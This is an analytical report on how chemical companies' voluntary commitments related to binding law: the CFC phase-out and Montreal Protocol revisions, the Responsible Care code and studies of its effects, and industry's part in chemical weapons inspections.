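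DuPont's executives gave a different explanation. Glas (1988), in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, wrote that the company's views had evolved with the best available science. Some evidence supports this. In 1986, DuPont's own scientists had new production figures showing that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. Their forecasts of damage depended on that growth. But the September statement also reported no persistent change in measured total global ozone over 20 years, and the cause of the Antarctic hole was still in dispute. The evidence gave DuPont a reason to accept a limit, but it was hardly strong enough to make an unwilling company accept one.

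European producers resisted controls, although they could read the same research as DuPont and, by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, had the same long-term interest in expensive substitutes. They suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough, and they accepted a limit on world production only if it left room for some growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended. Unlike DuPont, these companies had not lost their aerosol business, and their governments had been reluctant to regulate. This suggests that the threat of American law mattered a great deal, although fear of DuPont's technical lead could also explain the Europeans' resistance.

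Diplomats also contributed independently of the CFC makers. They adopted the Vienna Convention eighteen months before DuPont supported a protocol, and they added the trade measures and the concessions to developing countries, without which production might have moved abroad. They also agreed on stricter limits than DuPont had requested. The company wanted to limit growth and preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while EPA and environmental groups wanted to end CFC production within ten. The treaty's 50% cut was a compromise that DuPont accepted.

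Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary for the treaty. That is plausible, but we cannot tell from a single case whether the treaty would have failed if any one of them had been missing. DuPont's support broke the industry's united opposition and probably made an agreement quicker and stronger. Some treaty might well have followed without DuPont's support, given the Convention and pressure from EPA.

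Self-restraint by the CFC producers contributed little to the Montreal Protocol, because they had shown almost none. Johnson Wax arguably contributed more. Its decision to stop using CFCs helped to destroy the American market for CFC aerosols, which left DuPont with spare factories, thin profits and a grievance against European competitors. This route from restraint to a treaty was indirect and unintended, and it also depended on the federal ban, which made the loss of the market permanent.

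### The phase-out promise and the later cuts

On March 15, 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that NASA had assembled, published measurements showing that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined by 1.7–3%, and by up to 6% in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, and on March 24 the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

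A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. But the company's managers expected the findings to bring tighter rules, and they had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. Its vice-president for external affairs also argued that a competitor would take the credit if DuPont did not announce first. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that the main substitutes were still at least five years away and had yet to pass safety tests. A promising replacement for one solvent had just proved highly toxic to laboratory animals. DuPont was therefore taking a real risk, though it gave itself until about 2000 to finish the phase-out.

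The promise came too late to cause the 1987 treaty, but it may have helped strengthen the treaty. Falkner argues that companies' technical choices shaped the later revisions because governments relied on industry to show which cuts were feasible. In Germany, for example, the chemical company Hoechst supported an eventual phase-out in December 1988 and four months later set a target of 1995. The German government adopted a plan to cut CFC use by 95% by that year and pressed the rest of the European Community to follow. Hoechst had good reasons to leave the business, since CFCs made up only 0.5% of its turnover and Greenpeace was campaigning against it.

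The revisions mostly concerned CFCs and HCFCs. HCFCs are close relatives of CFCs that do less damage to ozone, and several producers were selling them as replacements.

| Meeting | End of CFC use in industrial countries | End of HCFC use in industrial countries |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | No date, only a 50% cut | No limit |
| London, 1990 | 2000 | Non-binding aim of 2040, or 2020 if possible |
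| Copenhagen, 1992 | 1996 for most CFCs | 2020, but 2030 for air conditioning in large buildings |
| Vienna, 1995 | Unchanged | 2020, with ten more years for servicing old equipment |

The best evidence for Falkner's argument comes from differences between the industries that used CFCs. Electronics companies had insisted they needed CFC-113, but in 1988 AT&T and a partner showed that a naturally derived product could clean circuit boards. Other companies changed their processes so the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, before the treaty's first compulsory cut. European aerosol makers also switched quickly, to cheap hydrocarbons. Their progress made governments more willing to set an end date for CFCs at a meeting in 1990. The electronics companies' progress weakened the chemical industry's case against controls on methyl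 chloroform, another solvent, which governments added to the treaty at the same meeting.

Refrigerator and air-conditioning manufacturers moved slowly. They relied on the chemical companies for replacements, and their use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. HCFCs, which they depended on, had much later deadlines than CFCs.

However, most of these technical choices followed the 1987 treaty, and companies expected stricter rules. One electronics manager told Maxwell and Briscoe's team that his firm preferred to change at its own pace because a ban was coming sooner or later. The binding treaty led companies to cut CFCs faster than it required, and their success then allowed governments to tighten it.

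DuPont did not always favour a fast phase-out. Before the London meeting, the European Community wanted to end CFC use in 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. DuPont doubted that a complete phase-out by 1997 was possible, and the meeting chose 2000, the date DuPont had set for itself. In January 1990 a DuPont official also warned Congress against assuming that other technologies could soon replace HCFCs, but Congress restricted HCFCs that year. The official was defending an important product, since DuPont planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand for CFCs with HCFCs.

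DuPont changed its position again once its substitutes were closer to market. In 1991 its executives encouraged EPA to bring the CFC deadline forward, and President Bush then moved it to the end of 1995. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs in 1994, but carmakers feared a shortage of coolant for the 140 million vehicles already on the road, and the US government asked the company to continue for another year.

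### The substitutes become the problem

Many manufacturers eventually replaced CFCs and HCFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Chemical companies had known about this concern since the late 1980s but went ahead with them anyway, and by 2016 HFC consumption was growing by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

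The companies again asked for an international limit. By 2014 the CFC lobby of 1980 had become the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy (Climate and Clean Air Coalition, *Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy*). In February of that year, it announced its support for negotiating an HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol (Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, 2014).

Then, in September, the White House announced a set of voluntary company pledges in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Obama Administration Partners with Private Sector on New Commitments to Slash Emissions* (2014). The pledges would cut HFC consumption by the equivalent of 700 million tonnes of carbon dioxide through 2025, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *US Government partners with private sector to reduce HFC emissions*. Members of one trade association, the Alliance for Responsible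 Atmospheric Policy, also promised to spend $5 billion on research and new equipment. In *Alliance Outlines CCAC Action Plan at UN Climate Summit*, the group pledged to support policies that would cut global HFC emissions by 80% by 2050, and called an amendment the best way to do it.

These pledges came before the binding rule, unlike DuPont's promise of 1988. But governments had already been negotiating for about five years, and the companies already wanted the amendment. They were also preparing to sell the next generation of chemicals. C2ES, a climate policy organisation, reported that by 2015 Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's business in these chemicals, and its rival Honeywell had commissioned new plants for alternatives that cause less warming. The pledges may have reassured governments that an amendment was affordable, but there is little sign that they started the process.

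Governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016. Industrial countries must cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80–85%, with deadlines between 2045 and 2047. The Ozone Secretariat projects that the amendment will prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon-dioxide-equivalent emissions by 2050, more than a hundred times what the 2014 pledges covered, though over a much longer period. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. By November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

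In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 ordered EPA to reduce the production and consumption of HFCs before the Senate approved the amendment in 2022. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Industry Associations Applaud EPA's HFC Allocation Rule* (2021), five business groups praised EPA's rule for sharing out the shrinking HFC supply, saying it helped American manufacturers keep a technological advantage over foreign competitors.

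That advantage depends on the government keeping to its schedule. In May 2026 EPA relaxed a separate set of rules that limit the global warming potential of refrigerants in new equipment, according to its *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026). Global warming potential is the warming from a kilogram of gas relative to that from a kilogram of carbon dioxide. New supermarket systems would have had to use refrigerants below 150 or 300 from 2027, but may now use refrigerants of up to 1,400 until 2032. EPA expects the changes to save $976 million by 2050.

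Several manufacturers objected to the delay because they had already paid for the transition. Chemnick (2026), in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda*, reports that HillPhoenix, which makes carbon dioxide refrigeration systems, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to prepare for the original deadlines. John Hurst, the Alliance's director, complained that the delay rewarded companies that had not invested, including foreign makers of older equipment. Trade groups challenged the rule in federal court in June (Slone, 2026, *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court*), and California sued in July (Chemnick, 2026, *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule*).

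McKenna (2026) reports in *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* that another Georgia manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, opposes the stricter rule and is suing EPA because it thinks the agency should have relaxed the limits further. The disputed changes leave the 2020 law's overall reduction in HFCs in place, and EPA (2026) accepts that it must carry out that law unless Congress amends it.

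## Did the chemical industry's safety code delay or prepare chemical law?

DuPont asked for a treaty on CFCs before it had given up much itself. The wider chemical industry, by contrast, made extensive promises about safety and pollution, partly in the hope of avoiding law.

The Bhopal disaster in India prompted most of those promises. On December 3, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant there and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King call it the deadliest industrial accident on record. The chemical industry's main response was Responsible Care, a code on plant safety, pollution and dealings with the public. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted some version of it.

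### How the code arose

The code predates the Bhopal disaster. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop (2004), in *Responsible Care*, trace it to a one-page statement of good intentions that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979. Only a dozen companies had signed it by 1983. Some others held back because their lawyers warned that a judge might use the statement after an accident to decide whether a company had been careful enough. In 1984 a poll showing wide public distrust, followed by Bhopal, overcame these doubts, and the association made the commitment a condition of membership.

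Companies acted together because they shared a reputation. When Dow Canada surveyed people around its plants in the early 1980s, those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself, while those farther away judged it by the industry as a whole. In the United States, favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. According to *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, only the tobacco industry had a lower rating in a 1990 American poll.

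The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted the code in 1989 and required all its members to follow it. The association's roughly 180 member firms made most of the industry's output. A company that disliked the code could leave the association and keep making chemicals.

The American version had ten guiding principles and six codes with over 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, workers' health, distribution and "product stewardship", which means looking after a product's safety after it leaves the factory. They required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out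 that a company could meet this requirement by using less office paper.

### From self-assessment to outside certification

At first, each American company sent the association an annual self-assessment of its progress, signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it never did. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

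Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice* describes how checking became stricter in stages. In 1994 the association offered an optional review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The team checked whether a company had a plan for, say, a transport accident, but not whether the plan worked, and the company decided who could see the report. In 1996 the board gave members until the end of 1999 to put all the practices in place, and had the names of slow companies passed to one of its committees. By July 2000 about half the members had gone through a review.

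Chemical distributors wrote a similar code in 1991 and enforced it much more strictly than the manufacturers did theirs. In 1998 their association made on-site audits by an outside firm compulsory, and it expelled nine companies that refused. Nash attributes the difference to pressure from customers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check their distributors, and a manufacturer could switch to another distributor. Most manufacturers faced no comparable pressure from their own customers, although Ford and General Motors announced in 1999 that their main suppliers would need certification to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

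In 2002 the American association adopted RC-14001, a standard that combined its code with ISO 14001 (Chemical Processing, *Responsible Care Meets ISO*, 2002). From 2005, sixteen years after the code began, members had to obtain outside certification.

### Did members pollute less?

Researchers could test the code only because a law had made data on chemical releases public. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the EPA. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, through 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and industry would normally release, and measured how far above or below that level each facility was.

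Members' plants improved more slowly than those of non-members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and the pace quickened after 1990. But members improved no faster than they had before the code, so the acceleration came from non-members, possibly because the code drew critics' attention to them.

However, companies chose whether to join, which can distort the comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company with old equipment would cut its pollution by 2% a year on its own and by 4% under the code, while a typical outsider cuts 6%. The member still looks worse, even though the code has doubled its rate of improvement. The comparison can also make the code look more effective than it is, if companies that already planned large cuts join to get credit for them.

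King and Lenox found that members were larger and better known than other firms, and polluted more for their size and industry. To account for lasting differences between firms, they ran a second test comparing each firm or facility with itself over time. Members still appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. It gives no sign that the code helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

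Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection differently. A company joins as a whole, often for reasons unrelated to a particular plant. If New Jersey regulators press Dow to clean up a plant there, for example, Dow may find it worthwhile to join, which also makes its Louisiana plant a member. The researchers used plant memberships that arose this way to estimate the code's effect.

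In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Average pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so this increase would cancel roughly four years of progress. An earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no reduction on average and, in some tests, a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than the absence of a benefit. The method also assumes that events at one plant do not affect pollution at another. If Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the resulting pollution to the code.

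Andrew King later gave a more favourable account in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business. He writes that the industry responded to his criticism by adding outside verification and a way to discipline members, and that this seems to have worked. He cites research with Michael Lenox and Ann Terlaak, which found that members were more likely to have environmental management systems and that plants with these systems later reduced their waste. But the comparison of members with non-members used data from 1995, long before certification became compulsory, so it cannot show that the reforms worked. Self-selection is also a problem, because companies that already had good management systems would have found the code easier to join.

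Two later studies tested compulsory certification by comparing how members and non-members changed after 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Auditors who check that a company has procedures do not necessarily make it pollute less. However, many members had already had an optional review by 2005, which would make any effect of the new rule harder to detect.

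### Fewer accidents

The code seems to have done more for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Because companies chose whether to join, the estimate relies on pressure from pollution regulators, which should encourage a company to join without otherwise affecting its accident rate. This is debatable, since a company under such pressure may also improve its safety. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods suggest a benefit, but the first estimate is more than four times the second.

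A shared reputation could explain why members had fewer accidents without polluting less. An explosion makes the news and hurts every company in the industry, whereas few people notice if a plant's routine emissions fall a little more slowly than they should.

Barnett and King measured how 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 affected the share prices of other chemical companies. Before Bhopal, a typical accident cut the share prices of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the adoption of the code, the loss was about 1.1%, and afterwards it was negligible. The loss shrank because accidents at members' plants did less damage to other companies' shares. Non-members' shares benefited as much as members' did, so non-members were free riding on the code.

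Investors may have concluded that an accident was now less likely to bring new regulation. If so, the code was having the effect its sponsors wanted. But Congress had passed major laws on chemical accidents in 1986 and 1990, so investors also had less reason to fear new ones.

### Canada, where the code met a bill

The code's influence on law is easiest to trace in Canada. While the industry was developing the code, the federal government was reviewing its main law on toxic substances, and the producers' association openly hoped to prevent strict US-style rules.

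Some of the code's content came from a proposal for law made in that same review. A group the government had set up to advise on the law recommended controlling chemicals "from cradle to grave". The association accepted the idea and wrote a code for each stage of a chemical's life.

The association maintained that voluntary programmes needed a government willing to regulate, but Moffet and colleagues report that it increasingly cited Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its own members. It also lobbied against parts of a plan to strengthen the government's powers under the Canadian Environmental Protection Act. Critics found this especially worrying because the disputed provisions would only have made it easier for the government to regulate chemicals later.

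Officials became more willing to accept promises in place of rules, for example on benzene emissions from chemical plants. The association's system for reporting emissions may also have influenced Canada's national register, which was less demanding than the American one. These are signs that the code mildly forestalled regulation. Moffet and colleagues caution that the code's exact influence is hard to establish, and that the government was also consulting more with other industries, including those without such a code.

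A voluntary code can also acquire legal force without a new statute. In Canada, a company can defend itself against most environmental charges by showing that it took reasonable care, which courts judge partly by normal industry practice. A widely adopted code therefore raises the standard a company has to meet, as the lawyers had feared. The effect is not automatic. In 1996 an Alberta court ordered Prospec Chemicals to obtain ISO 14001 certification, although the company had applied to join the association and its code.

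American companies instead gained less scrutiny under existing law. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned workplace safety inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones. Their overall chance of being inspected was no lower, because inspectors still came after accidents and complaints.

### The American right-to-know act

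The United States passed its most direct legal response to Bhopal before the full code existed. The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of October 1986 created local committees to plan for chemical emergencies. It also required the annual public reports on toxic releases that researchers later used to test the code.

The manufacturers' association started a voluntary programme of emergency planning and community outreach in 1985, which became the first part of Responsible Care. The programme resembled the act's emergency planning provisions and may have been a partial model for them. But it included nothing like compulsory public figures on each factory's pollution, and it did not stop Congress from requiring them. Bhopal prompted both the programme and the act, so the programme's starting a year earlier is weak evidence that it led to the act.

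Section 112(r), which Congress added to the Clean Air Act in 1990, requires companies that handle dangerous chemicals to plan for accidental releases. Coglianese and Nash (2006) observe in *Management-Based Strategies* that this section and Responsible Care, the industry's code, both try to change how firms manage themselves. The similarity could mean that Congress wrote the industry's approach into law, but Congress could also have taken it from elsewhere, such as the planning duties that earlier environmental law placed on government agencies.

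### Forty years of the Toxic Substances Control Act

Congress took far longer to reform its general law on chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let about 60,000 chemicals already in use stay on the market without a safety review. To restrict one of them, the EPA had to show that the risk was unreasonable and that it had chosen the least burdensome remedy. In 1991 a federal court struck down most of the agency's asbestos ban because the EPA had not met this test, and the agency rarely used its power to restrict existing chemicals after that.

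For years the manufacturers' association defended the 1976 law as adequate and pointed to voluntary programmes that supplemented it. These included Responsible Care and a programme, begun in 1998, that asked companies to publish basic safety data on the chemicals they made in the largest quantities. Responsible Care was therefore part of the argument against reform, but that does not show that it caused the delay. The industry would have had the money and motive to resist without it, and Congress passed few major environmental laws after 1990.

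The association backed reform of chemical law in 2009. By then several states were restricting chemicals on their own, and manufacturers preferred one national system. The threat of differing state rules explains this change of position better than the code does, since the code had already been in place for twenty years. The Lautenberg Act of 2016 requires the EPA to review existing chemicals and to judge their risks without regard to cost. It also overrides some state laws, as the industry had wanted.

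### REACH in the European Union

The European Union moved faster. In December 2006, governments and the European Parliament adopted the REACH regulation, which requires companies to register every chemical they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year and to supply safety data on it. A company that does not register such a chemical may not sell it. REACH thus requires industry to produce the evidence, whereas the American law of 1976 had left most of that work to the regulator.

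Cefic, the European chemical industry's association, said it supported the aims of the EU's REACH regulation but campaigned against its cost and complexity. American companies and the US government also lobbied against it. The final text required less data on chemicals made in small quantities than earlier proposals had. Cefic's members followed Responsible Care throughout, but the EU still adopted one of the world's most demanding chemical laws.

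Responsible Care was at most a minor model for REACH. The regulation's preamble says that industry should handle substances with "such responsibility and care" as safety requires, and the regulation makes companies pass safety information along the supply chain, as product stewardship does. But the code has no counterpart to REACH's registration system, deadlines or ban on selling unregistered chemicals. The dispute over the law was mainly about cost.

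### Plant security after 2001

The chemical industry used its safety code first to oppose a law on plant security and later to support one. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, American officials feared an attack on a chemical plant near a city. In 2002 the manufacturers' association added a security code to Responsible Care, which required members to assess their sites' vulnerabilities and fix them. That year a Senate committee approved a bill that would have made such assessments compulsory and pushed companies towards safer chemicals. The industry lobbied hard against the bill, arguing among other things that its members were already acting, and the full Senate never voted on it.

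Within a few years the association was asking for federal rules. Its members had paid for fences, guards and assessments, while many companies outside the association had not. Congress authorised a security programme in 2006, and the Department of Homeland Security issued the standards in 2007. Companies had to assess their vulnerability and write a security plan, much as the code required, and the department could accept a sufficiently good private programme in place of its own. The law did not require companies to switch to safer chemicals, which had been the most disputed part of the 2002 bill.

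The chemical industry's safety code may have helped the industry defeat a stricter 2002 bill and then obtain a law closer to its own practice. This is the strongest American example of the code serving as a model for law, and also a plausible example of the code forestalling stricter law. The main uncertainty is whether the 2002 bill would have passed without the code, because the White House and many senators had doubts about the bill.

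The programme's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023, when Congress failed to renew it, although the manufacturers' association had asked for an extension. The association's members still had their code, but the government could no longer enforce the federal standards against any company, including those that had never joined the association.

### A voluntary procedure that became a treaty

Responsible Care spread around the world without producing a treaty of its own, and its national versions differed a good deal. Moffet and colleagues note that in many countries a company could belong to the industry association without adopting the code, and that many programmes in developing countries had no outside checks. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993, but few countries have ratified it.

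A different voluntary code did become a widely accepted treaty. In the 1980s, companies were exporting pesticides that their own governments had banned, often to countries that lacked the staff to assess the danger. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) adopted a code of conduct on pesticides in 1985, and the UN Environment Programme adopted guidelines on trade in chemicals in 1987. In 1989 both bodies added a procedure called prior informed consent, which worked as follows:

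1. A government that banned or severely restricted a chemical, for health or environmental reasons, notified the UN bodies.
2. If the chemical qualified, experts prepared a summary of the risks and sent it to an official contact in every participating country.
3. Each country replied that it would accept imports, refuse them, or accept them on certain conditions.
4. The UN bodies circulated the replies, and exporting countries were expected to make sure that their companies respected them.

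None of this was legally binding. The pesticide makers' international association, then called GIFAP, had at first opposed prior consent, and the 1985 code left it out. Campaigners and developing countries kept pressing for it, and some legislators in exporting countries proposed national export controls. GIFAP eventually accepted the voluntary procedure, which was less burdensome than different export rules in each country, and the industry later supported a treaty as well.

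At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments called for a binding version of the voluntary procedure by 2000. They began negotiating it in 1996 and adopted it as the Rotterdam Convention in September 1998. The convention took effect in February 2004, and countries continued to use the voluntary procedure in the meantime.

The convention kept much of the older voluntary system, including the notifications, risk summaries, national contacts and import replies. The same two UN bodies run it, and its first list of 27 chemicals came from the voluntary procedure. By 1998 about 150 countries had taken part in that procedure, so negotiators knew that it could work and roughly what it would cost. This continuity is much better evidence that voluntary rules were written into law than the general resemblance between Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act.

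But governments wrote the 1989 procedure for governments to follow, so it was soft law rather than self-restraint by companies. The chemical companies' contribution was to stop opposing it.

Making the procedure binding also made it harder to add chemicals. Under the voluntary version, a ban in one country could be enough to add one. The convention generally requires bans or severe restrictions in two regions, a review by a committee, and the consensus of all the parties. A few countries have used the consensus requirement to keep chrysotile, the most common form of asbestos, off the list since 2006, even though the committee recommended adding it. The United States signed the convention in 1998 but has never ratified it.

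## Why did chemical firms accept weapons inspections when drug firms resisted them?

Under the Rotterdam Convention, governments exchange notices about hazardous exports. The Chemical Weapons Convention places greater demands on companies because it subjects private factories to international inspections. American chemical manufacturers helped write the inspection rules and then lobbied the Senate to ratify the treaty. A few years later, American drug companies opposed similar visits under a proposed addition to the Biological Weapons Convention, and in July 2001 the US government rejected the entire proposal.

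### Precursor sales in the 1980s

A 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but let countries make and store them. Diplomats in Geneva began work on a complete ban in the early 1970s and made slow progress. In the 1980s, Iraq used chemical weapons on a large scale against Iran. The ingredients of these weapons, known as precursors, often have ordinary industrial uses, and Iraq had bought many of them from foreign companies.

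Some governments responded in 1984 by forming the Australia Group, whose members agree on common export controls. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, members had to refuse a licence if they feared that a listed item would end up in a weapons programme. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, adds that the group sent companies an informal "warning list" of goods to watch. Where no legal control applied, companies decided for themselves whether to refuse a suspicious order.

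Not every company showed restraint. The West German firm Imhausen-Chemie helped Libya build a plant at Rabta that Western governments believed would make chemical weapons, and the affair became an international scandal in 1989. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), from Vrije Universiteit Brussel and GRIP, concluded from the affair that countries needed national and international export controls. Companies' own curbs on precursor sales therefore did little to forestall legal controls, and the failures of those curbs strengthened the case for them.

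### The Canberra pledge

The treaty talks had stalled partly because negotiators could not agree on how to separate weapons-related chemicals from those in commercial use, or how to check compliance. In September 1989 Australia's foreign minister, Gareth Evans, brought governments and chemical companies together in Canberra to get the talks moving again. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to help achieve a ban. Until then the major producers had disagreed about inspections, which threatened their trade secrets.

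Like DuPont's 1986 statement on CFCs, the pledge asked governments for a binding rule and did not offer self-restraint in its place. It also came late. The United States had proposed a draft treaty with compulsory inspections in 1984, and the chemical industry had been active in the talks since 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by the Indian government's National Authority CWC. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, credits the later progress to the end of the Cold War and to Iraq's attacks. Negotiators finished the text in September 1992. The Canberra conference probably made inspections easier to agree on, but the companies had not started the process.

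### How companies shaped the inspection rules

The US delegation invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it in 1978, about a decade before the association adopted Responsible Care. Trade associations in Australia, Western Europe and Japan advised their own governments.

Companies and governments also tried out the draft rules at working plants. An archive kept by CBW Events, which follows these negotiations, lists an Australian paper on one such trial from June 1986. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearing record, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the association's president, Frederick Webber, said his members had tested the inspection and record-keeping rules "over and over again".

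At the same hearing, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection of a plant that made rocket propellant. Samples taken outside the building revealed the ingredients and much about the process, all of which was classified.

The final treaty concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals and the largest producers. Most of the thresholds below come from *U.S. Government Concerns With A Compliance Protocol*, a set of slides by Brown, a Commerce Department official. The numbers of American sites are estimates Senator Joseph Biden gave at the 1997 hearing.

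| Chemicals | When the rules apply | US sites or companies |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and direct precursors with little or no commercial use | Inspectors check the amounts made, used, shipped and stored | 11 |
| Schedule 2: precursors with limited commercial use | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3: precursors with wide commercial use | Above 30 tonnes | About 100 |
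| Other organic chemicals | Above 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Up to 1,800 |

Each company above a threshold sends its government an annual declaration, which the government passes to the OPCW. The Commerce Department expected about 2,000 American sites to file one. More than 90% of them needed only a short form giving the plant's location and rough scale of production.

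In routine inspections, inspectors check that the declarations are accurate and that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors don't need to suspect a violation to carry one out. The department expected routine inspections at about 40 American commercial sites a year. Beforehand, the government and the OPCW agree on rules for inspecting the site, and the company can take part in the talks.

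A challenge inspection follows when one member suspects another of breaking the treaty. It can take place anywhere, including at undeclared sites. The treaty's 41-member Executive Council can stop it only by a vote of 31 members within 12 hours. In the United States, a company can still refuse entry until the government obtains a search warrant.

Companies protect their secrets during a challenge inspection through "managed access", in which the inspectors and the host government negotiate what the inspectors may see. Managers can turn off computers, lock up documents or cover equipment, but the government must then make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concerns in another way.

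### The 1997 Senate vote

The convention also limits members' trade with countries outside it, as the Montreal Protocol does. Members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members three years after the treaty took effect. If the Senate refused to ratify, the ban would stop American exporters from selling those chemicals to member countries.

Webber's association relied heavily on this argument, but its numbers were questionable. In 1996 it claimed that as much as $600 million a year in exports was at risk. By the time of the hearing, its estimate was $500–600 million for imports and exports together. Senator Jesse Helms, who led the opposition, replied that a single pesticide accounted for more than half of the association's latest estimate of lost sales, and that most of that pesticide went to countries that had also not ratified the treaty. Even the original $600 million was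 only 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports.

Exporters might also benefit from the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it might eventually loosen US export controls on trade with other countries in the treaty, which would give the industry a "strong incentive" to support it. Webber angrily denied that his members wanted to weaken those controls.

Smaller companies had more reason to worry. Helms pointed out that the association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical feared that a visitor could learn his company's methods from a production line's layout and temperatures. Donald Rumsfeld, a former secretary of defense, had told the committee a week earlier that large companies cope easily with regulation, which is a barrier to smaller ones. His point matches Denicolò's model, in which a leading firm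 gains from a rule that costs its rivals more.

The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26. Tucker calls the industry's endorsement crucial, which is plausible because approval required 67 votes and the treaty would have failed if eight supporters had switched sides. Opponents found it harder to argue that inspections would ruin American business when the main regulated industry supported the treaty.

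### The biological treaty's missing inspections

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no verification system. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, August 2000) explains that many countries saw little military use for such weapons when they negotiated the treaty, so cheating seemed less of a danger than it did later.

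Members began exchanging information each year from 1987, without a legal duty to do so. Suspicions grew after the Cold War, when the world learned of a huge secret Soviet programme, and in 1995 governments began to negotiate a legally binding protocol. The drafts included:

- annual declarations of sites that a country could misuse, such as biodefence laboratories and vaccine plants;
- challenge inspections of suspected violators;
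- visits without any accusation, either to randomly chosen sites or to clear up a question about a declaration;
- field investigations of alleged attacks and suspicious outbreaks of disease.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main US drug industry association, endorsed the convention's goals in 1996. It accepted declarations and challenge inspections but opposed visits made without an accusation. It argued that such visits were unlikely to catch or deter a cheater, and that a company would bear the expense and might lose secrets or get bad publicity. In a letter that Brown quotes, PhRMA and two other associations called clarification visits "low-threshold challenge inspections".

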